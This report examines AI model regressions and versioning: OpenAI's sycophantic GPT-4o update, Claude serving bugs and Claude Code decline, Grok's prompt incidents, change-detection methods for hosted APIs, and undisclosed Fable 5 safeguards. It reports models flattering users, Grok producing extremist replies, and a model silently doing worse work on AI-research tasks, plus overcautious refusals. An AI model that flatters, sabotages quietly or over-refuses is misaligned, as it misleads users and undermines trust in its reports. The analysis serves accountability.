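For the April 2025 update, OpenAI combined several adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

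Suppose a parent says a double dose of fever medicine worked well last time and asks whether to give it again. To use invented numbers, the old rewards might score a polite correction 0.3 points above an answer that agrees. If the thumbs reward and another adjustment each cut that lead by 0.2, either change alone leaves the correction ahead by 0.1. Together, they put the agreeing answer ahead by 0.1, and training then pushes the model towards agreement. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

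The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, even though its published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users, so they had little chance of catching sycophancy toward someone without bad intentions, such as a parent who wants reassurance.

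OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people on the old one. The users who tried the new version liked it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the update had just trained the model to earn better ratings. Good ratings were therefore weak evidence that the model was better for people, because they might only have shown that the training had worked.

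The remaining check was hands-on use by experienced staff, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI also maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to return to the new version daily. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal test finding. Either way, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post-mortem suggests.

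The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

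The rollback didn't remove the problem completely. It restored a version from late March, which was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The default model became noticeably less validating only in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

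The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. An update that was live for less than a week can't explain most of these, and one of the best-known cases began in March. But the cases do show why labs should test for flattery before launch.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. The problems had three separate causes, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes based on Anthropic's post-mortem.

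The first was a routing error that sent some requests to the wrong servers. It was related to the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The second was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It disrupted the step in which the model produces each token, so some answers contained odd characters or broken code. It affected two Opus models for about three days from August 25, and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

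The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that turns an engineer's code into instructions for a chip. Before a model picks its next token, the system makes a shortlist of the most probable ones, and the bug could make that shortlist wrong. For example, the weights might give the correct dose of a medicine a 90% probability, and the system could still drop it from the list and choose another number. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

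Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. The same question could get a good answer or a bad one, depending on which server handled it. A developer who repeated a customer's request on an unaffected server would find nothing wrong.

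An average score can also hide a fault like this. Suppose Claude normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, and a fault halves its accuracy on 2% of requests. Its overall score falls by 0.9 points, about as much as chance alone commonly shifts a score on a test of 1,000 questions. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the score would fall by about 7 points. That drop is easy to see, but only if the lab runs the test on the affected servers during the bad hour.

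User reports were noisy too, because a company that hears complaints about declining quality every few months can easily mistake a real fault for the usual grumbling. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* mentions similar complaints in August 2024, and users' accusations in 2023 that OpenAI had made GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making major changes.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, shows how slowly the company came to understand the problem. One bug had affected Sonnet 4 since August 5 and got worse from August 29. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it had found and addressed all the root causes. It credited detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

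Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that the example test Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed the outputs, whereas an ordinary software test would check them automatically. He was also unimpressed that Anthropic's main remedy was more evaluations of the model. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug. A small test that compares the shortlist with the correct one would catch such an error directly, but an evaluation of the whole model could reveal it only through a faint effect on thousands of answers.

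### Nearly seven weeks of trouble with Claude Code

The three changes behind Claude Code's decline were a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and a limit on the length of answers. The first two overlapped, and the third began only after Anthropic had fixed both. The changes affected different users at different times, which again made the decline look broad and inconsistent.

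Anthropic's tests caught the first regression, at least in part. Before Anthropic lowered the default effort level to medium on March 4, 2026, it had found that medium gave slightly less intelligent results with much less waiting on most tasks. It thought this was a good trade, but users disagreed. The company then made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default. It reversed the decision on April 7. Better tests might have measured the loss more accurately, but Anthropic would still have had to decide whether the speed was worth it.

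The second change, on March 26, contained an ordinary bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Tests rarely cover that condition, and an automated test that runs for a few minutes cannot reach it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. One was a server-side experiment with message queuing that applied only to staff. The other changed how the tool displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10.

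The same bug also used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic normally stores text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to process it again, but the repeated deletions kept preventing this reuse. Some customers complained that Claude was forgetful and others that they were hitting their usage limits too soon, with no sign in the complaints that the two problems had the same cause.

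Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about. It also didn't measure how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on harmless changes.

The length limit went out on April 16, the same day as Opus 4.7, so a customer who noticed worse code that day would naturally have blamed the new model. Even when Anthropic later tested the prompt line by line, only one evaluation showed the 3% drop. The company attributes the damage to the length limit combined with other prompt changes.

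Outside measurements were no clearer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two firms measured different things, and Veracode compared models rather than Claude Code before and after the changes. A manager at Anthropic who saw figures of 47%, 3% and 1% could reasonably have doubted that they described the same problem.

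Anthropic's early replies made things worse. Its executives first attributed the performance problems to deliberate changes, made to reduce delays and respond to feedback, and pointed out that the public list of updates had mentioned them. This was partly true, since one of the three causes was deliberate, but many users felt blamed. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, and that a detailed explanation weeks later can't replace it.

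### The causes these incidents share

The most basic cause is that nobody had a test for the property that failed. Counting negative flips wouldn't have helped, because the count covers only the questions in the test. A flattering model could give the correct dose on 1,000 plainly worded questions and have no negative flips. To find the fault, the test would need questions from parents who are confidently wrong, so that agreeing with them means giving a bad answer. Finding the Claude Code fault required a test with an hour's pause in it.

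Labs also tested changes one by one and then shipped them together. Ten changes allow 1,024 versions, including the unchanged one, so labs can't test every combination, but they can test the one they release. OpenAI did so with GPT-4o and still missed the flattery because it didn't measure flattery. Separate testing therefore better explains why the cause was hard to trace than why the update was released. With Claude Code, where the damage involved several lines of a prompt, testing those lines together on a broad enough set of evaluations might have caught the problem.

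Staff often used a different version from customers. Software companies normally have employees try new features first, but this means the people best able to notice and diagnose a fault in the customers' version are not using it. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

OpenAI had already tried this remedy on Codex, its programming tool, after users complained of a decline in autumn 2025. It moved all its employees to the customers' setup, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on and off for some users), and began sorting through over 100 user reports a day. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one. One was slightly worse results on some older hardware, which the team withdrew. Another was a bug that made the model switch languages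 mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Even this search missed a serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer who writes as johnzfitch, traced it to a version released on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. A security measure in that release deleted settings that some programs need in order to find fast mathematical libraries. On affected machines, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI had evaluated every version of the tool from 0.40 onwards, and the fault arrived in 0.43, so the tests covered versions with and without it. They probably missed it because it appeared only on computers with particular setups.

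The developer reported the fault on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. According to the note attached to the fix, the company had added the security measure as a precaution, not because of a known problem. Finding the cause of the fault had taken more than three months. Using the public version therefore helps only if employees also use it on the kinds of machines and projects that customers have.

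### xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. Its failures in 2025 were more basic, because at least one seems to have involved no testing.

In the early hours of May 14, somebody edited Grok's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing xAI's review process for such edits. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and users noticed, according to Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor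 Grok's answers around the clock.

The next failure came less than two months later, at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, when an update to the software around Grok brought old instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company experimented with the instructions to find the cause, much as Anthropic did with its prompt, and blamed three passages.

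One instruction told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The other two told it to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. These look harmless, and a reviewer might well have approved either. But when the post was extremist, matching its tone meant writing something extremist. A test with a few hateful posts, like those people write on X every day, would probably have revealed the problem.

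The May promises may not have covered this change, because it was a code update that happened to alter the instructions, and a rule about editing prompts could easily miss that. The promise to publish prompts also had a gap. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness didn't appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, so even outsiders who read those files carefully would not have seen it.

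xAI did keep publishing. Later in July it changed Grok 4's prompt to stop the model searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, and put the new text on GitHub. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), it was regularly releasing the prompts used across its products, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their frontier systems. That makes xAI unusually open about its prompts, at least as of that date. But a reader still can't confirm that the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

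### How well the promised reforms held up

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, and its notes on the o4-mini rollback in June 2025 explained why it had made the update and why it withdrew it. Automated monitoring caught that fault. But in January 2026 OpenAI took more than three weeks to correct the shortened reasoning time on one ChatGPT setting, a mistake much like those in Claude Code.

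OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block launches over bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides a partial test of those promises. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without that personality, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples.

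As in April 2025, a reward had an effect that nobody intended and no test measured. Goblins are harmless, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI would miss something dangerous. But it shows that adding a test for sycophancy doesn't protect against the next unwanted habit. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they started testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The model's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to suppress the goblins. Staff impressions led to a patch this time, but OpenAI didn't have to give up a launch, which would be a much harder test of its promise.

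Anthropic's record is also mixed. After the 2025 faults, it promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating user reports. In spring 2026, its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users described, but Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. Perhaps the reforms worked where the earlier faults had been, and the new faults arose in a part of the product the reforms didn't cover.

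The 2026 promises were more specific. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that it would wait before releasing any change that might make the model less capable, then release it gradually. Outsiders can't easily check either promise. The company also promised to explain its product decisions in more depth, but Fable 5 launched that June with research safeguards that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the company removed them the same month. The promise to explain decisions was about Claude Code, so the undisclosed safeguards didn't strictly break it, though customers may not care about the distinction.

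In late November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Anthropic denied training it to do so and attributed some of the reports to an overcautious model. That explanation is plausible, since Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many harmless requests before. But a user whose task goes badly can't tell excessive caution from a hidden restriction, and Anthropic's use of hidden restrictions a few months earlier made the dispute harder to settle.

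### Which incidents labs choose to explain

All three post-mortems followed loud public complaints. Flattery and forgetfulness are easy to notice, but if an update made Claude slightly worse at calculating children's medicine doses, most parents would have nothing to compare the answer with, and there might never be enough complaints to start an investigation.

Labs also decide which incidents to explain. On November 27, 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began failing more often than usual. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) says the company identified the cause and deployed a fix, but doesn't name the cause. Few people would expect a detailed explanation of a short outage, but Anthropic chose to leave the cause out, and a lab could do the same with a more embarrassing fault.

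Nobody outside the labs can estimate how often tests miss a regression. That would require the number of updates, the number of regressions that tests caught and the number they missed, but post-mortems give only a few examples of missed regressions. Counting those examples would also make the most open companies look the worst. OpenAI's promise to announce subtle updates and their known limitations would help outsiders count updates, but it doesn't cover the updates that its tests stopped.

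## What makes two models the same version

Outsiders would need a rule for deciding when a model has changed in order to count its updates, and companies that build on hosted models need one too. Suppose a pharmacy chain tests a model on 1,000 questions about medicine doses, likes the results and puts the model in its app. A month later the model has the same name, but the provider may have kept less of it constant than the pharmacy thinks, so the results may no longer apply.

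### Three standards of sameness

Under one standard, two models are the same version if their weights are identical. Anyone with both files can check this by comparing their hashes, which are short codes that change if even one bit of a file does. Customers of a hosted model don't have the file, so they have to trust the provider.

A broader standard requires the whole served system to be the same, including the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers, the router, the settings, and the software and chips that run them. Only the provider can check all this, and even a provider can lose track of it, as Anthropic did in 2025 when its servers developed three separate faults.

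Another method is to compare the models' answers instead of their parts. A model picks each token partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt can vary, and a fair comparison has to use probabilities. By this standard, two models are the same if, for every prompt, they give each possible answer with the same probability. Nobody can try every prompt, so a test can show that two models differ but can't prove that they are the same.

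The pharmacy cares about answers, and those server faults showed that the same weights can produce different ones. A developer can also change the stored weights without changing the answers by merging an adapter into the model, because W + BA gives the same result, apart from rounding, whether the system adds the two grids in advance or as it runs.

| Pair | Same weights? | Same served system? | Same answers? |
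|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | No | On most topics |
| A model and its compressed copy | No | No | Mostly, with some flips |
| A model before and after a system prompt edit | Yes | No | No, though the difference may be small |
| A model with its adapter separate, and merged | No | No | Yes, apart from rounding |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat and in Codex, August 2026 | No | No | No |

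The last pair had the same name and failed all three standards, while the first pair has two names and one set of weights.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and other hard cases

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls them "two configurations" of one model. Anthropic considers their performance effectively the same when no classifier intervenes. Someone could treat them as one model when using either to plan a holiday, but not when assessing the risk of cyberattacks. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, which Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at.

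The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cover more than two systems. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, so a company that builds on Fable 5 gets a different product from the one its staff use in the app. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists the model with its biology safeguards removed and its cybersecurity safeguards in place. The launch announcement calls this arrangement Fable 5 in one paragraph and Mythos 5 in another. Since then, Anthropic has replaced Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology classifiers without changing its name. In September 2026, it reused the pair of names for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again describes as one model in two configurations.

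A new system prompt can matter as much. Before launch, Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. It largely addressed this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and is working on a training fix for future models. But the new prompt doesn't apply to the API, so a company building a counselling service there gets the same weights without the correction, and has to find the problem and write its own instructions.

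Compression is a harder case because rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 changes most of them, yet most users would notice no difference. Rounding is more likely to change an answer when the model was already close to giving a different one. If the model gives the right dose of a drug a probability of 95%, rounding is very unlikely to change which dose ranks first. If it gives the right dose 50.2% and a wrong one 49.6%, a tiny change in the weights could reverse their order. A host that serves compressed copies of an open-weight model under its original name may be misleading users if a version is defined by its weights, even if the name is honest when a version is defined by its behavior.

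Labs have to judge whether safety tests on one version of a model apply to another. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its biological red-teaming on an earlier version without harmlessness training. It expected that version and the final one to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities, which is probably right, but it did not compare them directly.

For most purposes, the served system is the best thing to record, because any of its parts can change the answers. The weights matter more for tracing where a model came from. Comparing answers helps check what the provider says about the served system and the weights.

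### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

Providers offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot name refers to a version that the provider says it will keep unchanged, while an alias points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. The pharmacy's test results stay relevant for longer if it uses a snapshot. If it uses an alias, it gets corrections automatically, but they may break things that worked before.

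| Provider | Example of a fixed name | Example of a name that moves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | chat-latest |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-6 | claude-sonnet-4-5 |
| Google | gemini-3.5-flash | names ending in "latest" |

Until its 4.6 generation of models, Anthropic put a date in the name of each snapshot, and the shorter name without a date was an alias. From that generation on, the name without a date is the snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that these newer names point to the latest version. It is an easy mistake to make, because an older alias and a newer snapshot name can differ by only one digit. In Claude Code, however, Anthropic does use short names such as "opus" and "sonnet" as aliases for the latest model of each type, so a programmer's model can change while the setting stays the same.

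Anthropic also makes the most explicit promise of the three. It does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it releases any new version under a new ID. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the code that picks each token, all of which can change. Anthropic says that if a stable model starts behaving differently, a change in this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

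With that wording, Anthropic makes a narrower promise than it did before, but one it can keep. In autumn 2025, its *Choosing a model* described models with the same snapshot date as identical across all platforms, and told developers they could rely on "stable performance across different environments". Identical weights alone can't ensure that stability.

Google makes a weaker promise, that stable models "usually don't change". It points its "latest" names to each new release and emails customers two weeks before each change.

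OpenAI advises developers who want consistent behaviour to use pinned versions and write their own tests, according to a copy of its API reference hosted by Apidog. But OpenAI's terms are confusing. *Deprecations*, its list of models it is retiring, calls chatgpt-4o-latest a "snapshot", even though "latest" suggests a model that changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 6, 2026 records an update to the chat-latest "snapshot". In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. A customer can't safely infer from the word "snapshot" or a specific-looking number that a model will stay the same.

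### Testing for a silent change

Customers can check these promises only by sending questions and studying what comes back. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set this up as a hypothesis test on an endpoint, an address where one provider serves one model. Let P be the probabilities of its answers last month, and Q the probabilities today. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

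P = Q

The tester collects a sample from each period and calculates how far apart the two samples are. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if P and Q are equal. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed.

Testing with ordinary benchmark questions is expensive. Asking one endpoint 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. An earlier project that tested five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

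Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 for 100%, −0.69 for 50% and −2.3 for 10%. These numbers contain much more information than the token. If a token's probability falls from 61% to 59%, a single reply will probably look the same, but the log probability falls from −0.49 to −0.53.

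The difficulty is that log probabilities also move when nobody has changed the model. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Different chips add more variation. So the method takes several samples from each period, averages each token's log probability, and measures the mean gap over all m tokens:

S = (1/m) × Σ | āᵢ − b̄ᵢ |

Here āᵢ is token i's average before and b̄ᵢ is its average after. If one token moved from −0.50 to −0.53 and another from −1.20 to −1.15, S would be (0.03 + 0.05)/2 = 0.04. To see whether 0.04 is unusual, the tester mixes the samples from both periods, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates S. If only three of 1,000 such shuffles give an S of 0.04 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

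### How small a change the log-probability method can detect

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. They scored each detection method by the chance that it gives an altered model a higher reading than an unaltered one. Tracking log probabilities scored 0.915, the algebra questions scored 0.878, and an established method that compares longer answers scored 0.670.

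The new method could reliably detect one step of full fine-tuning on a single example. Like every other method, it had more trouble with low-rank adapters. In the smallest model, one step of adapter training changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of full fine-tuning, and it took 256 adapter steps to change them about as much. This weakness matters less in practice because most real patches involve more than a few steps of training.

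Sending one request an hour costs $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. The researchers could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers, but only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The researchers don't know why.

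They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests would have raised about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint. They therefore flagged a change only if S rose far above its usual level and also exceeded 1.0, which means that the probabilities had shifted by a typical factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would almost certainly have fallen below that limit. The 37 suspected changes are therefore probably all fairly large, even though the method can detect smaller ones in the laboratory.

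None of the 37 were among the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself, which is decent evidence that it keeps its snapshots fixed. Open-weight models accounted for 34, partly because the researchers mostly tracked open-weight models. But those also changed more often, about once a year per endpoint, compared with about once every four years for the endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. So someone who chooses an open-weight model for its stability may lose that stability by using it through a host.

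Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm what had changed. Of the four providers they wrote to, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the suspected changes probably affected only how the system converts numbers back into text, since the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

### A method that needs only the text

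*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), by much of the same team, describes a way to detect changes without log probabilities. The researchers look for what they call border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place.

The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of token is. The model gives each token a score. If the two leading tokens' scores differ by d and the temperature is T, then, ignoring all other tokens, the leader's probability is

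1 / ( 1 + e^(−d/T) )

When the scores are tied, d is 0 and each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update moves the scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token's probability rises to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 100,000 samples to be reasonably sure of the change. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough to see the change.

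Rounding and the noise in busy servers produce many exact ties, which should otherwise almost never happen. To find them, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep the prompts that get different replies. They found at least one such prompt on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how thoroughly they searched. The method fails if the provider hides the start of the model's output, as Amazon does with the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

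The tester takes 50 reference samples for each of five such prompts, then checks the endpoint by sending each prompt three more times. One prompt would not be enough, because a tied prompt gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. This happens on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

This method scored 0.90 overall on altered versions of nine small models, and 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, about 16 times as much as tracking log probabilities, mostly because each check takes 15 requests instead of one. The best of the other methods that use only the text scored 0.61 at the same price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

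The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, one of which had a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. The company recorded this in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have seen only the old name.

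Both methods are good at detecting changes to the weights because retraining usually affects every answer a little, even the answer to "x". They are much worse at detecting changes that affect only certain topics, such as Anthropic's new classifiers for Fable 5. If a provider adds a classifier that blocks questions about viruses, the endpoint will respond to "x" exactly as before. The pharmacy would still need to repeat its 1,000 dosing questions from time to time, although it could use a cheap hourly test to decide when.

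### Names and numbers

Companies control the names of their hosted models, but Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, has no official system of version numbers, and people put whatever they like in the name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models on the site and found 148 naming practices. For 41% of changes to weight files, neither the name nor the documentation showed that anything had changed.

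The models came from only 299 base models, mostly by fine-tuning or quantization, but only 17% of the derived models had a word for the method in their names. A developer who finds a fault in a base model would have trouble using names to find the derivatives that inherited it. The study is two years old and the site has grown since, so the exact percentages probably no longer hold.

Ordinary software often uses a convention called semantic versioning. In version 2.4.1, the 2 is the major number, which goes up when a change may break programs that rely on the software. The 4 is the minor number, for new features that shouldn't break anything, and the 1 is the patch number, for corrections. An engineer can often install a new patch version without reading about it.

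On Hugging Face, version numbers did not reliably show what kind of change a model had undergone. New major versions came with an average of 31 changes and new minor versions with 10, so people seemed to save major numbers for bigger releases. But when Ajibode and colleagues sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no significant difference between the types of change in major and minor versions.

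The version numbers in well-known models' names are a poor guide to what an upgrade will break. In Sheng and Lu's comparisons, upgrading from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 lost about nine times as large a share of right answers on school mathematics problems as upgrading from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. An engineer going by the numbers alone would have expected the Qwen upgrade to lose the larger share.

Version numbers work for software because a program has an interface, a list of what it accepts and returns, and its maker can usually tell whether a change breaks it. A language model's interface is just text in and text out, which almost no update breaks. OpenAI therefore counts changes in a model's behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible, or non-breaking, though it warns developers that the same prompt could work differently in a new snapshot. A change classed this way could still make the pharmacy's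 app give a wrong dose.

Version numbers could still serve two narrower purposes. A provider could number the parts of its system separately, as in "weights 5, prompt 12, classifiers 3", so that customers could see which parts had changed, though not how the answers had changed. It could also publish a test and reserve the patch number for updates that get wrong no more than, say, five of 1,000 questions the old version answered correctly. Customers would then know exactly what a patch number meant, but not how the update affected answers to questions outside the test. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users might have qualified as a patch under this rule, since OpenAI's tests didn't measure flattery.

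### Safeguards that users couldn't see

If testing can't reveal every change and version numbers can't show what changed, customers depend on what the provider discloses. Anthropic gave them reason to worry about that dependence when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026.

The company limited Fable 5's help with tasks such as designing the systems that train the largest models, because it wanted to avoid helping rivals build powerful models that might lack adequate safeguards. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, these limits would not be visible to users. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, instead of handing the request to another model as it did for questions about biology or hacking.

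The methods included changing the user's prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal state in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning that trains only a few numbers, such as an adapter. An adapter effectively changes the weights, so a flagged request handled with one might not even have met the weights standard. Log-probability tests on "x" would have found nothing. The safeguards were also there from launch, so outsiders had no earlier version to compare with.

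Anthropic had described the policy in the system card, but it hid each use of it from users. A researcher whose training code came back with mistakes couldn't tell whether they reflected Fable 5's normal ability or whether the safeguard had weakened it. Anyone measuring how well the model does AI research would have unknowingly published results that reflected the safeguard. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called degrading the model's work without telling the user "shockingly hostile".

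Anthropic changed course within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement from the company's developer account. Anthropic said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for refusing. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests, which let the company launch sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The same day, it rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and listed the edits in a changelog at the front.

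Hiding the safeguard could make it harder to evade, since an attacker who gets a notice after every blocked attempt knows when to try different wording. The visible classifiers for cybersecurity needed a very wide safety margin. But a false positive does much more harm when it is hidden. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another model, but without one they may build on worse code without realizing it. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but users had no way to check this.

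Providers should at least announce that something has changed, but some hosts don't. Users benefit more from knowing which part changed, and even more from knowing what the new version does worse. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to describe the known limitations of its updates, which would be the most helpful kind of disclosure if the company keeps its promise. Providers can reasonably withhold a classifier's exact rules for security, but they can still announce that they have a new classifier.

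### Retiring a version

A snapshot that never changes also keeps its faults. If the pharmacy's snapshot states the wrong dose of a fever medicine, and the provider corrects this only in a newer version, customers will keep being told the wrong dose until the pharmacy switches versions or the provider retires the old one.

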